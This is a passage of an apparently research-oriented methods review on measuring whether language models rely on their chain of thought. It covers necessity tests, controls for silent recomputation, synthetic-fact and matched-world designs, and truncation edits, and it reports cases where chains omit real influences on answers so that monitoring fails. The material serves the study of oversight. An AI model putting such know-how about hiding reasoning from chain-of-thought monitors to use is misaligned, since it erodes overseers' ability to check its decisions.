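Average accuracy can hide large differences between questions. A model with a question-only accuracy of 6% may have a small chance of getting each question right, or may be certain to get six in every hundred right. In *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026) apply a stricter rule to each question. They count the chain as necessary only if the model gives the target answer a probability below 0.01 when it has to answer without a chain.

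They were building on Emmons and colleagues, who distinguished tasks that require a chain from tasks that don't, and expected monitoring to work when the chain is needed. As Bürger and colleagues describe the argument, earlier failures of monitoring occurred on tasks the models could do without a chain, so the chain could be a rationalisation of an answer the model had already computed.

Bürger and colleagues thought this distinction too coarse, because a model may need its chain for one part of a task and not for the part that a monitor cares about. They proposed a series of levels. Their example is a model that diagnoses patients, with a monitor that tries to tell whether a patient's age influenced the diagnosis:

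- Level 0: the model may be able to reach the diagnosis without a chain.
- Level 1: the model needs the chain to reach the diagnosis, but perhaps not to take age into account. For example, it might use the chain to convert laboratory values into familiar units and then factor in age silently at the end.
- Level 2: the model needs the chain to take age into account, for instance because age subtly biases the reasoning throughout.
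- Level 3.m: taking age into account requires at least m forward passes in a row that are mainly about age. A forward pass is one run through the network, which produces one token.

To test for Level 1, they began the model's reply with "The final answer is:" and measured the probability of the target answer. A researcher who can see only the replies would need about 300 in a row without the target answer to be 95% confident that the answer's probability is below 0.01.

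The rule requires questions that the model often answers correctly with a chain but that are too hard for it to answer immediately. The questions must also have many possible answers, because guessing among four options gives each a probability of 0.25. Bürger and colleagues used records of thyroid patients with 10 possible diagnoses, descriptions of patients with 48 possible diseases, and profiles of athletes from 14 Olympic sports. Even a uniform guess among 48 diseases gives each a probability of about 0.02, so a question passes only if the model, answering immediately, gives the correct disease a lower probability than that. Multiple-choice questions with planted hints, a common test of faithfulness, did not meet the rule, because a model can repeat a hinted answer without reasoning.

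Even chains that were necessary for the answer left out important influences on it. On thyroid cases that passed the rule, the patient's sex influenced at least 19% of Qwen3-8B's correct answers, and a field labelled "query on thyroxine" influenced at least 24%. The chains almost never gave either as a reason.

Bürger and colleagues then checked whether the model could have added these influences at the end. They took chains the model had written without seeing the relevant detail and stopped each one where the model had settled on an answer. They inserted the detail into the prompt, kept the model's internal state for the chain fixed, and recomputed only the answer. This reproduced about 7% of the full effect for sex and 14% for the thyroxine field. Most of the influence therefore seems to have passed through the chain, which puts these cases at Level 2 or above.

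In an editing study, the 0.01 rule makes it unlikely that the model recomputed the whole answer from the question, if the forced answer showed everything the model could do without the chain.

### Why a weak control underestimates recomputation

A model that fails when it gets only the question may succeed if it also sees worked examples, reads the question several times or has filler tokens to compute over. An edited chain can provide similar help. For example, replacing a chain with 300 dots gives the model 300 extra tokens to compute over, which a question-only control doesn't provide.

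Greenblatt's questions that chain several facts together show how much this can matter. One three-hop question asks for the state flower of the US state whose place in the order of joining the union equals the age at which Pushkin died. The filler was a count from 1 to 300:

| Model | Two-hop, no filler (%) | Two-hop, filler (%) | Three-hop, no filler (%) | Three-hop, filler (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
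| Gemini 3 Pro | 46 | 60 | 18 | 34 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 17 | 31 | 5 | 7 |

GPT-4 got only 3.9% of the three-hop questions right, and no model did much better than chance with four hops. Greenblatt also asked models to add two facts, such as an element's atomic number and the age at which someone died. Claude Opus 4.5 got 64.7% of these right from a bare prompt, and 85.7% when the prompt included ten examples and five copies of the question.

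No single kind of help is always best. *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats* reports that Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy on generated arithmetic was 53% with a bare prompt, 68% with ten copies of the problem and 32% with filler. The experimenter should try several versions on a separate set of questions and keep the most accurate one, so that luck doesn't inflate the result. The wording of the filler seems to matter less. Dots and lorem ipsum raised Opus 4.5's score on competition mathematics about as much as counting did.

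A prompt without filler or repetition is probably adequate for small open models. Claude Opus 3 was the first model in Greenblatt's tests to gain measurably from either, and several later models gained nothing.

The text around a question can also make it harder to answer. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) describes models with 8 billion parameters that reached about 50% accuracy on simple two-hop questions about birth years. Most of their advantage over guessing disappeared when the experimenters added 500 tokens of background text. The control should therefore include the same background text as the edited run.

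If the control underestimates r, the range for true use is too narrow. For example, if the flip rate is 0.30 and a bare prompt gives r = 0.45, the range is 0.30 to 0.75. If a better prompt raises r to 0.60, the top of the range rises to 0.90.

### What frontier models can do without a chain

In *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, Ward, Gould and Woodruff tested 14 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.5, on 43 benchmarks. They reported each model's time horizon, which is how long a person typically takes on tasks the model gets right half the time. Without a chain, GPT-5.5's horizon was about three minutes, and horizons had doubled roughly every year since 2019.

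These figures are rough, partly because Claude Opus 4.7 estimated many of the human times. Ward and colleagues regard them as a lower bound on silent reasoning, since reasoning models may be unused to answering immediately and might do better with other prompts.

Extrapolating the trend gave a horizon of about seven minutes by 2028, but GPT-6 Astra seems to have passed that in 2026. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* puts Astra's horizon at probably 15 to 40 minutes. Astra did so well on the existing tasks that this estimate has to assume ten hypothetical benchmarks of longer tasks on which Astra would score zero. Without that assumption, the estimate is 2.5 hours.

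The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found a similar jump in mathematics. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), it wrote that several properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, without written working Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. No model AISI had tested before got past problems that would take about 6 minutes.

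Accuracy on particular tasks is more useful than a time horizon for planning an editing study. The post on Astra compares it with GPT-5.5, although the two had different prompts:

| Task, with no chain | GPT-5.5 (%) | GPT-6 Astra (%) |
|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM1K) | 84 | 97 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | 64 | 89 |
| Competition mathematics | 39 | 77 |
| Multi-step lookup | 63 | 100 |
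| Abstract pattern puzzles (ARC-AGI-2) | 1 | 55 |
| Sudoku | 25 | 31 |
| Crosswords | 14 | 24 |
| KenKen (number puzzles) | 3 | 15 |

Even these scores can understate Astra's ability, since 500 filler numbers added about 12 points in competition mathematics.

Without a chain, Garcia's 3-billion-parameter model could answer 6% of GSM8K problems, while Astra answers 97% of the problems in GSM1K, a newer set written to resemble GSM8K. Deleting Astra's chain on problems like these could reveal almost nothing about whether it had used the chain. Large multiplications, which used to require written working, now have the same problem. Baherwani and colleagues found that GPT-5.5 got 98.5% of four-digit multiplications right without filler and 100% with it. A chain can still make a difference on Sudoku, crosswords and KenKen.

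Memorised answers may account for some high scores. Greenblatt found that Opus 4.5 could answer 80% to 90% of the problems in several well-known mathematics collections without a chain, and did about equally well on easy and hard ones, which suggests memorisation. In an editing study, memorised answers should still count towards r, because the model can fall back on them after an edit. Researchers still need to run the control on their own questions rather than rely on a published benchmark score.

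*GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning* (Subramani) used newly written questions, so memorisation is unlikely to explain its results. To answer one of them, the model has to work out which inventor Belgrade's airport is named after, count the letters in the surname, and name the element with that atomic number. Without a chain, Astra always got it right and GPT-5.6 Sol did so 30% of the time. When the question described Belgrade as the farthest-downstream national capital on the Danube instead of naming it, Astra fell to 70% and Sol to zero. This was an informal test of 24 prompts, but it shows how adding a hop can make a question hard enough to answer without a chain that editing the chain is informative again.

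Subramani suspects that Astra's architecture helps, because it passes information through the same layers more than once. OpenAI has found that some architectural changes improve reasoning without a chain. A control run on one model may therefore be a poor guide to its successor, even if the two perform similarly with a chain.

### Filtering selects unusual questions

If researchers drop every question that the model can answer without a chain, the remaining questions are harder than average, and the model may rely on its chain more for them than it usually does. A high flip rate on these questions is good evidence that the model used its chain to answer them, but it doesn't show that the model would use its chain on the dropped questions.

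Filtering also raises the share of questions with mistakes in the answer key. Suppose the key is wrong for 20 of 1,000 questions, and the model's answers match the key on 900 without a chain. Nearly all of the 20 will be among the 100 questions that remain, so the share of faulty questions rises from 2% to about 20%.

Filtering by question-only accuracy can also leave questions that the model can't answer even with the chain. Garcia kept only the Hard-v3 problems on which question-only accuracy was below 50% over three runs. Qwen solved 18% of these with the chain, which left little accuracy for a corrupted chain to reduce.

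Filtering on a few test runs is also noisy. A question that the model can answer 40% of the time will pass Garcia's filter about 65% of the time. Anyone who filters this way should use new samples to remeasure question-only accuracy on the questions that pass. Bürger and colleagues drew two separate batches of 1,000 chains, one to select cases and one to score them, because using the same chains for both biased the results.

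Sorting questions into groups by r avoids some of these problems. Suppose a study of 100 questions has a flip rate of 0.37 and an average r of 0.56, which puts true use between 0.37 and 0.93. On 40 of the questions, r is 0.05 and the flip rate is 0.80, so true use is between 0.80 and 0.85. On the other 60, r is 0.90 and the flip rate is 0.08, so true use is between 0.08 and 0.98. The overall figures hide the fact that the study has a clear result for the harder questions and almost none for the rest.

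### Controlling for the steps that remain

Question-only accuracy is the right comparison when an experimenter deletes the whole chain. It can be badly misleading when the experimenter deletes only one step, because the model can still read the others. For example, Kimi-K2.5 could rarely answer without the chain, but it almost never changed its answer when experimenters deleted a single sentence.

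Garcia gave a model the opening steps of a known correct chain and made it answer immediately. Accuracy was 2% with no steps, 5% with one, 27% with two, 53% with three and 99% with the whole chain. If an experimenter cut these chains after the third step, the model could still answer about half the questions, although the question-only control would give r = 0.02.

For truncation, then, the experimenter can repeat the control at each point where the chain might end. Bürger and colleagues did something similar at 20 evenly spaced points in each chain. For the deletion of a single step from the middle, the control has to ask for the missing information itself. Suppose the chain reads "The performer of Imagine is John Lennon. John Lennon's spouse was Yoko Ono", and the experimenter deletes the first sentence. The control would ask who performed *Imagine* and require an immediate answer in three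 conditions:

| What the model can read | What a correct reply shows |
|---|---|
| The question only | The model can recover the name from the question or its weights |
| The question and the steps before the deletion | The model can recover the name from those sources or the earlier steps |
| The question and all the remaining steps | The model can recover the name from any available source, including later steps |

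Here the first two conditions are the same because nothing comes before the first sentence. In a longer chain, any rise in accuracy from one row to the next shows how much the added steps contribute. The experimenter can use the accuracy in the last row in place of r when calculating the range for true use.

This control probably overestimates recomputation, because asking for the performer tells the model exactly what to retrieve, a cue it doesn't get after an ordinary deletion. The resulting range will therefore tend to be too wide, which is safer than being too narrow.

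A model may also give the same final answer without being able to supply the missing information. In the *Imagine* example, it can copy "Yoko Ono" from the second sentence without knowing who performed the song. To rule this out, the experimenter would have to remove every later step that states the deleted information or anything derived from it. If the answer still doesn't change, and the model can't supply the missing name, the model probably wasn't relying on the deleted sentence.

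## Building questions from synthetic facts

A question-only control measures how often a model can recompute an answer, and synthetic facts make recomputation harder. These are invented facts that cannot have been in the model's pretraining data, so the weights hold no second copy from pretraining. Researchers can also make as many as they need, which matters for recent models such as GPT-6 Astra. These models can answer so many ordinary questions without a chain of thought that few would be left to test.

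The model still has to get the invented fact from somewhere, and that source may remain available after the edit.

### Three places for an invented fact

Balesni and colleagues invented a set of characters for their experiments. Russ is married to Hay, and Hay was born in a city called Showing. One of their questions is "In which city was Russ's spouse born?" Suppose a model writes "Russ is married to Hay" and then answers "Showing". An experimenter deletes the sentence and makes the model answer again.

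| Where the model finds the invented facts | What it can still do after the deletion |
|---|---|
| In the prompt | Read both facts again |
| In the weights, through fine-tuning | Recall each fact separately, and perhaps combine them silently |
| Only in the chain | Read whatever the experimenter left in the chain |

Putting the facts in the prompt is easiest, but the model can then get the answer from the prompt instead of the chain. Its weights hold nothing about Russ, but it can still find Hay's name in the prompt. Balesni and colleagues gave Llama 3 8B Instruct, a small open model, the two facts it needed, mixed with facts about ten other couples. It answered some of the two-hop questions correctly without a chain. An experimenter can prevent this by removing the facts from the prompt once the model has written its chain. Zaman and Srivastava did much the same when they deleted the professor's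 hint and kept the chain.

Fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of examples, puts the facts in the weights. Each fact is then redundant in the chain of thought, as Lennon's name was in the *Imagine* example, but the model may still need the chain of thought to combine the facts. If the model cannot get from Russ to Showing without writing Hay's name, deleting the name and forcing an immediate answer will make it fail. If it is allowed to write more text first, it can restate the name.

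An experimenter can also write the invented facts into the chain and nowhere else. Deleting them then leaves the model with no source for them, so the answer should nearly always change. But the model didn't write this text, and couldn't have, because it had no access to the facts. The experiment shows that the model can read a sentence someone else supplied, which is weak evidence about how it uses its own reasoning. An experiment on the model's own chain requires the facts to be in the prompt or the weights when the model writes the chain.

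### Teaching a model about Russ and Hay

Balesni and colleagues carried out the most thorough test of the fine-tuning option. They studied whether models can combine two facts without writing out the reasoning, and didn't edit any chains. Whether models can do this determines how much an edit could reveal.

They generated 693 triplets, each made up of a person, that person's spouse and the spouse's city of birth. For each triplet they wrote four question-and-answer pairs: one asking for the spouse, one asking for the spouse's birthplace, and two asking the two-hop question, answered once with a chain of thought and once without. They then paraphrased every pair 30 times, since a model trained on only one wording of a fact may memorise the sentence without learning the fact.

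| Set | Triplets | One-hop pairs | Two-hop pairs | Training pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrated | 450 | Training | Training | 450 × 4 × 30 = 54,000 |
| Undemonstrated | 243 | Training | Test only | 243 × 2 × 30 = 14,580 |

The demonstrated set was meant to teach the models the general skill of combining a marriage with a birthplace. The experimenters then tested whether the models could apply that skill to the other 243 triplets, for which they had seen both facts but never the two-hop question. Each test prompt included 20 worked examples. When the models had to answer without a chain of thought, the experimenters also checked that the reply did not mention the spouse.

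The experimenters fine-tuned Llama 3 8B Instruct, Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o. All four models recalled the individual facts perfectly and answered the new two-hop questions well with a chain of thought, but they did no better than chance without one. For the two open models, the experimenters could also measure the probability the model gave to the right city. Without a chain of thought, it was about the same as for a city drawn at random from the other answers, so these models had not made even partial progress.

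Two attempts to help Llama also failed. A model processes text through its layers in a fixed order, so it has to look up Russ's spouse in an earlier layer than Hay's birthplace. Balesni and colleagues trained the marriages into the first half of the layers they used and the birthplaces into the second half, but accuracy stayed at chance. They already had reason to doubt that order was the whole problem, because if facts landed in random layers, about half the pairs should have been in the right order anyway, and accuracy should have been about 50%. They then rewarded the model for representing the spouse internally as it read the question. It learned to do so for the training questions but not for new ones.

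The models could combine facts silently in other conditions:

| How the model learned the two facts | Two-hop accuracy without a chain |
|---|---|
| Both synthetic, in separate training documents | Chance |
| Both synthetic, in the same training document | Above chance |
| The same, with facts about ten other triplets mixed in | Chance, but better than random on probability |
| Both synthetic, in the prompt | Above chance |
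| One synthetic and one natural | About 20% |

For the last row, they taught Llama invented facts about fictional people, such as that Nadia Hassan-Virtanen's favourite programming language is Scala. They then asked about real properties of Scala, such as who created it. Across 17 sets of such facts, the model recalled the invented facts more than 99% of the time and the real ones about 65% of the time. Assuming it could succeed only when it knew the real fact, it silently combined the two facts in roughly 31% (20 / 65) of the cases where that was possible.

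It is unclear why two invented facts are so much harder to combine. Balesni and colleagues suggest that the model learns "Hay" as an output when trained on the marriage and as an input when trained on the birthplace, and that its internal representations of the name in these two roles don't match. Writing the name in a chain of thought turns the output into an input. They leave open why a single natural fact makes such a difference.

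Separately trained facts are close to ideal for an editing study. If a model answers correctly with a chain and is at chance without one, r is close to zero, and the flip rate should be close to the true rate of use. But the fine-tuning data included 450 × 30 = 13,500 worked chains, and leaving them out made the models much worse at answering with a chain. A high flip rate would therefore show how a model uses the kind of chain it was trained on, which may not be how it uses chains in general.

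Balesni and colleagues end by warning about spurious successes and spurious failures. In a spurious success, a model seems to reason silently but has memorised the answer or learned the two facts together. In a spurious failure, an artificial set-up prevents a model from doing something it can do with knowledge it acquired normally. Their own main result could be a spurious failure if read as a general limit on language models. Anyone who repeats the design with a newer model should remeasure its accuracy without a chain of thought.

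### Invented facts can still be guessable

A model may be able to guess an invented fact. In *FICTIONALQA*, Kirchenbauer, Mongkolsupawan and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o invent events, write about each one in several styles, including news articles, blog posts and encyclopedia entries, and write questions about the events. They asked GPT-4o each question with and without the relevant document, and for their accuracy tests they kept only the questions it could not answer without the document.

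Even so, fine-tuning on the documents improved accuracy on multiple-choice questions about events held out of training, and by only slightly less than for events in the training set. Kirchenbauer and colleagues could not tell how much the models had learned about particular facts and how much about the general style of the invented world. They also suspected that the documents overlapped more than intended.

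Experiments that fine-tune a model on invented facts should therefore also test it on invented facts left out of training. If the model beats chance on these, the excess should be counted in r. The format of the training text also matters. Models memorised structured lists of facts quickly but were least able to use facts learned this way to answer questions. They did better after training on varied documents.

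### Natural facts that rarely meet

Some researchers use real facts instead of invented ones, but look for combinations that a model is unlikely to have seen. In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues (2024) give the example of a question asking which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. A model could answer "the United States" just by associating the country with Johansson, as it could link *Imagine* to Yoko Ono.

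SOCRATES is a dataset of 7,232 two-hop questions. A search of 4.8 billion documents found none that contained both the subject and the answer of any question in the dataset. The dataset also excludes questions that a model could answer with the subject removed. Each model was scored only on questions where it knew both underlying facts, to separate failures of reasoning from missing knowledge.

GPT-4o answered 92.8% of these questions correctly with a chain and 7.6% without. Its accuracy without a chain varied widely with the type of linking fact. It got 84.5% right when the fact was a country, as in a question about the national anthem of the country where a university is located, but only 5.7% when the fact was a year. The overall figure is close to the latter because 6,975 of the 7,232 questions are linked by a year. On a comparable set without the filters, models scored about three times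 as high without a chain.

Researchers editing GPT-4o's chain of thought could have learned a lot from the questions about years but little from those about countries. These are 2024 models, though, and the filter leaves both facts in the weights. The filter makes an answer harder to recall in one step, but a model that can combine two recalled facts without writing them out will still recover the answer after an edit. Invented facts that the experimenter puts in the prompt and later removes don't have this weakness.

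### Matched worlds

Low accuracy on invented questions is hard to interpret by itself because the questions may just be difficult. Researchers therefore write two versions of each question, one real and one invented, that differ only in names and similar details.

*LLMs' Reading Comprehension Is Affected by Parametric Knowledge* (Basmov, Goldberg and Tsarfaty, 2024) is a small early example of this approach. It compares three kinds of text. "Bigos is a stew" agrees with a model's stored knowledge of the Polish dish, "Bigos is a cake" contradicts it, and "Zorg is a stew" does neither, because Zorg is made up. The researchers wrote 50 questions for each kind, all answered in the text.

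GPT-4, two versions of GPT-3.5, Llama 2 and Mixtral all did almost perfectly on the first kind, but they could have recalled the answers instead of reading the text. On the contradictory texts, both versions of GPT-3.5 scored below 70%, as did GPT-4 with one of two prompts. On the imaginary texts, all the models were again nearly perfect. Invented names are therefore a better comparison than false statements about real things, because they remove the help of stored knowledge without contradicting it. However, the models made more errors on imaginary texts with hypothetical statements, such as "If Zorg were a stew". Chains of thought often contain such suppositions, so it is safer to build test questions from plain statements.

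Gu, Bhat and colleagues (2025), in *SYNTHWORLDS*, applied the idea to a whole network of facts. They took 161,000 facts from Wikidata, a public database, and renamed every person, place and organisation. Geoffrey Hinton became Caleb Ardent, and Toronto became Metrovale. Each new name had to suit the type of thing it named, so a river still sounded like a river, and related names had to change together, so the University of Toronto became the University of Metrovale. They also moved every date by 39 years, which preserved the order of events and the time between them.

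A language model then wrote documents about the renamed world, and a second step put the real names back to create the matching real-world documents. This order stopped the model from adding facts from memory. A model writing about Austria might mention Vienna unprompted, but it has no stored facts about a country with an unfamiliar name.

Gu and colleagues define the knowledge-advantage gap as

Gap = score in the real world − score in the synthetic world

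They tested it with 1,200 questions of two or more hops. GPT-5-mini's scores below are F1 scores, which measure how far the words of its answer overlap with the correct one, on a scale of 0 to 100:

| What the model could read | Real | Synthetic | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| The question only | 21.6 | 0.2 | 21.4 |
| Documents from a single search | 49.8 | 24.4 | 25.4 |
| Documents from repeated searches between reasoning steps | 54.3 | 38.1 | 16.2 |
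| All the relevant documents and some irrelevant ones | 88.1 | 90.1 | −2.0 |

The model could answer almost nothing about the synthetic world from memory, scoring 0.2, which confirms that the renaming worked. Searching between reasoning steps narrowed the gap, mostly because it found more of the right documents. With all the relevant documents available, the gap disappeared or reversed. The other three models with published scores in this condition did better in the synthetic world by 4.9 to 10.3 points, possibly because memories of the real world distracted them on the real-world questions.

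Stored knowledge can affect an editing experiment even when the gap is near zero. GPT-5-mini scored about 90 in both worlds when it had all the documents. If an experimenter then removed a fact from the documents and the chain, the model might recall it in the real world but have no way of recovering it in the synthetic one. The gap measures how much stored knowledge raises the score, so it can miss knowledge that the model would use only if a fact were missing.

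### Familiar names and the benefit of a chain

Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues published a more tightly matched set of questions in *MemoReason* (September 2026). They wrote 12 questions about each of 100 introductions to Wikipedia articles on famous subjects, then made ten fictitious versions of each article by replacing names, dates and numbers. This produced 12,000 fictitious questions.

When numbers in an article are changed, they must stay consistent with each other. If an article reports fourteen casualties, with nine injured and five dead, the new injured and dead counts must add up to the new total. The researchers wrote rules of this kind for each article and used a solver to find numbers that satisfied them. An AI system drafted the annotations and questions, and 15 people spent about 200 hours checking them, correcting almost half of the question-and-answer pairs.

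All nine models could read the article as they answered, so they needed no stored facts, but they all did worse on the fictitious versions. On reasoning questions whose answers changed with the names and numbers, accuracy fell by 6.5 to 8.1 points. Averaged over all question types, Claude Sonnet 4.6's accuracy fell from 95.7% to 92.3%.

The models' errors suggest that the drop in accuracy on fictitious questions did not come from losing the ability to recall answers. A model relying on memory should often give the real-world answer to a fictitious question, but such answers made up only 1.0% to 3.2% of mistakes on reasoning questions, depending on the model. Familiar names seem to make reasoning easier in some other way, which Tighidet and colleagues did not identify. They also found no clear relation between how often names appeared in one model's training data and how much that model's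 accuracy fell.

The same study also tested the effect of a chain of thought by comparing two versions of the open model OLMo-3-7B. The Think version writes a chain before answering and the Instruct version does not. On reasoning questions, Think outscored Instruct by 15.0 points with real names and 12.6 points with fictitious ones. The chain therefore helped slightly more with real names, whereas it should have helped less if the model had been using stored knowledge in place of the chain.

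This is weak evidence against masking. Think and Instruct had different training, so the chain may not explain the whole difference between them. The article was also in the prompt throughout, which meant that neither version had to fall back on its weights. A cleaner comparison used one model, GPT-OSS-20B, at three settings for how much it reasons:

| Reasoning effort | Real (%) | Fictitious (%) | Gap |
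|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 90.8 | 87.7 | 3.1 |
| Medium | 94.3 | 89.9 | 4.4 |
| High | 92.7 | 88.3 | 4.4 |

The changes in the gap were not statistically significant, so more reasoning neither removed the advantage of familiar names nor clearly increased it.

### A two-by-two design

A researcher can estimate how much stored knowledge masks the effect of an edit by combining matched worlds with an editing test. The model answers real and synthetic versions of each question, both with the chain of thought intact and with it edited. If stored knowledge lets the model recover from the edit, accuracy should fall less on the real versions than on the synthetic ones.

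Drop = accuracy with the chain intact − accuracy with the chain edited

Masking = drop in the synthetic world − drop in the real world

The facts have to be available when the model writes its chain but not afterwards, or it will read them again in both worlds. One way to arrange this is as follows:

1. The model reads a document in its real or synthetic version and writes a chain.
2. The experimenter removes the document and cuts the chain just before it states the answer.
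3. The experimenter leaves the rest of the chain intact or deletes one fact from it.
4. The model answers immediately.

A question from MemoReason suits this design. It asks how many years passed between the liberation of Velanthor, an invented place, and the formation of the Sovereign Pact Stability Council. The document gives the years as 1938 and 1949. With both years in the chain, the model only has to subtract to get 11. If the experimenter deletes 1938, the model has no way to recover it. If the question were about the real version of the article, the model might remember the missing year.

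Suppose the results are as follows (the numbers are invented):

| World | Chain intact (%) | Chain edited (%) | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real | 92 | 80 | 12 |
| Synthetic | 88 | 28 | 60 |

The estimate of masking is 60 − 12 = 48 points. A researcher who tested only the real questions would have seen a drop of 12 points and might have concluded that the model hardly used its chain. With 200 questions in each world, the margin of error on the 48 points would be roughly 8 points, so a study of this size could easily detect masking this large.

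The estimate assumes that the model uses its chain equally in both worlds. It may not, since a model has more reason to consult its notes about Velanthor than about a country it knows well. In the toy model of the flip rate, with u for use and r for recomputation, and with no recomputation in the synthetic world, the difference between the drops is

(u in the synthetic world − u in the real world) + (u × r in the real world)

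Only the second part is masking. If the model uses its chain 60% of the time in both worlds and can recompute 80% of the real answers, the drop is 60 points in the synthetic world and 0.6 × 0.2 = 12 points in the real one, and all 48 points of the difference are masking. But if the model uses its chain only 30% of the time in the real world and can recompute 60% of those answers, the real drop is still 0.3 × 0.4 = 12 points. Masking then accounts for only 18 points, and the other 30 come from the difference in how often the model uses its chain. A question-only control on the real questions can help tell these cases apart.

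There is some evidence that models write different chains in the two worlds. Gu and colleagues also had models navigate from one page to another by following links. When GPT-5-mini could see only the links, in 48% of its steps in the real world it mentioned a fact it had not yet come across, such as that Ghent is in Belgium. It could not do this in the synthetic world. Experimenters could make the chains match by taking one from the synthetic world and putting the real names back, as Gu and colleagues did with their documents, but then the real-world chain would no longer be the model's own.

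Comparing drops in points can also mislead when the starting accuracies differ. If accuracy falls from 90% to 45% in the real world and from 60% to 30% in the synthetic one, the drops are 45 and 30 points, so masking seems to be negative. But the model lost half of its correct answers in both worlds, so the share of correct answers lost is worth reporting alongside the drop in points.

A larger drop in the synthetic world could also mean that unfamiliar text makes the model easier to disrupt. To check, the experimenter can delete a sentence that is irrelevant to the answer. If this also causes a larger drop in the synthetic world, part of the 48 points comes from the unfamiliar text making the model easier to disrupt.

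SynthWorlds has a real and a synthetic world but no edited chains of thought. MemoReason adds a comparison of models with and without a chain. Balesni and colleagues also compared answers with and without a chain, using synthetic facts in some models and natural facts in others. None of these studies edited a model's chain in matched real and synthetic versions of the same questions, so they did not measure the size of the masking effect in this design.

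### What else changes with the names

Renaming the things in a question is meant to change only what stored knowledge the model has about them, but it can change several other features of the question.

Tokenisers often encode a common name as one token and an unusual one as several. A name like Tarvien Molquesp, from MemoReason, probably takes more tokens than a famous politician's, so deleting it removes more text and the model has more to copy correctly. Balesni and colleagues chose names that are single tokens for Llama 3, such as Russ and Hay for characters and Showing for a city, but "showing" is an ordinary word with its own associations. In a two-by-two study, it would be better to match real and invented names by token count, using the tokeniser of the model under test.

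Replacing real facts with synthetic ones can make questions easier or harder. With all the relevant documents in the prompt, models did better with invented names in SynthWorlds and worse in MemoReason. Among other differences, MemoReason changes numbers as well as names, includes arithmetic, and tells models not to explain their reasoning, whereas SynthWorlds asks them to reason first. A researcher therefore can't use either study's results to correct for the change in difficulty, and has to measure accuracy with the chain intact in both the real and synthetic worlds.

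Replacing names and replacing numbers can also have different effects. On questions whose answers stayed the same, new names alone lowered the accuracy of OLMo-3-7B-Instruct by 3.8 points, while new numbers and dates had no clear effect. For Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, new numbers and dates lowered accuracy by 4.5 points and new names had no clear effect.

Partial renaming can reveal the real identity. Gu and colleagues mention that changing Tokyo to Torioka still suggests Japan, and that a mountain 8,848 metres high is Everest whatever its name. Similarly, if a document says that einsteinium was named after a scientist, that scientist must be Einstein, even under a false name. They left out identifying measurements like the mountain's height and removed pages with leaks like the einsteinium one. As a final check, they told a model that the names in each document were false, asked it to guess the real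 subject, and discarded every page for which it guessed correctly.

A leak makes masking look smaller because it lets the model use its stored knowledge in the synthetic world too. In the invented example, if the model recognises the real subject in a fifth of the synthetic questions and can recompute 80% of those answers, the synthetic drop falls from 60 points to 60 × (1 − 0.2 × 0.8), or about 50. The estimate of masking then falls from 48 points to 38.

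Mixing real and invented names in one document can also make a statement about a familiar person false. Tighidet and colleagues replaced different shares of the names and numbers in their articles. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did worst when they replaced 80%, with 91.9% accuracy, and improved by less than a point when they replaced everything. Six of the seven models they tested this way showed some recovery with full replacement, so replacing everything is the safer choice for the synthetic half of the design.

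Synthetic facts also lose their value if they get into training data. MuSiQue, a set of multi-hop questions from 2021, was meant to be unanswerable without the text supplied with it. According to Gu and colleagues, Llama-3.3-70B now scores over 26 on it without any text. Their synthetic worlds cost $372 to build, so a researcher can afford to generate a new world for each study. About half the money went to checking that no model could guess the real subjects.

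## Truncating, paraphrasing or blanking the chain

An experimenter can truncate a chain of thought, paraphrase it or replace it with filler without adding false statements. These edits remove different things, so an unchanged answer means something different after each one.

| Edit | What it removes | What it leaves | What an unchanged answer means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truncation | Everything after the cut | The earlier steps | The model can finish from the earlier steps, the question and its weights |
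| Deleting one step | That step | All the other steps | The model can do without that step while it has the others |
| Paraphrase | The exact wording | The information | The answer doesn't depend on the exact wording |
| Shuffling sentences | The order of the steps | Every sentence | The answer doesn't depend on the order |
| Filler | All the content | Extra tokens to compute over | The model can answer without the content if it has room to compute |
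| Text from another chain | The content of one or more steps | The length and style of the text | The model can do without that content, and the new text didn't mislead it |

The last column describes what the model can do after the edit, which may differ from what it did in the unedited run.

### Cutting the chain short

Reasoning models often write thousands of tokens, and many of their answers stay the same when much of the chain is cut. In *Your Models Have Thought Enough*, Han, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a small open model, on 500 mathematics problems. They kept the first part of each chain, added a sentence saying the model had enough information, and made it answer. The model kept over 90% of its correct answers with the first 75% of the chain, about 75% with the first 50%, and nearly 50% with the first 25%.

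They concluded that the model gathers the essential information early and that later steps contribute little. But the model may have relied on the later steps in the full run and done the same work without writing it out when they were missing. This pilot experiment also had no condition without a chain, so some of the surviving answers may not have depended on any part of it.

Searching the remaining text for the final answer would separate some of these cases. Reasoning models often reach an answer and then check it over many steps. If the remaining text contains the answer, the model can copy it, and the experiment shows only that the model didn't need the checking.

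Truncation also turned some wrong answers into right ones, and did so more often when less of the chain remained. Han and colleagues attribute this to overthinking. These flips are better evidence of whether a model uses its chain than unchanged answers are. If a model answers correctly from a quarter of its chain but wrongly from the whole chain, the later text probably caused the error, which means the model was using that text. Recomputation is also less likely to hide the chain's effect when the original answer is wrong, because a model that solves the problem again will often not repeat the same mistake, though it may repeat one that comes from a false belief stored in its weights. Some answers would change on a second run anyway, so the experimenter should repeat the unedited run to measure how many do.

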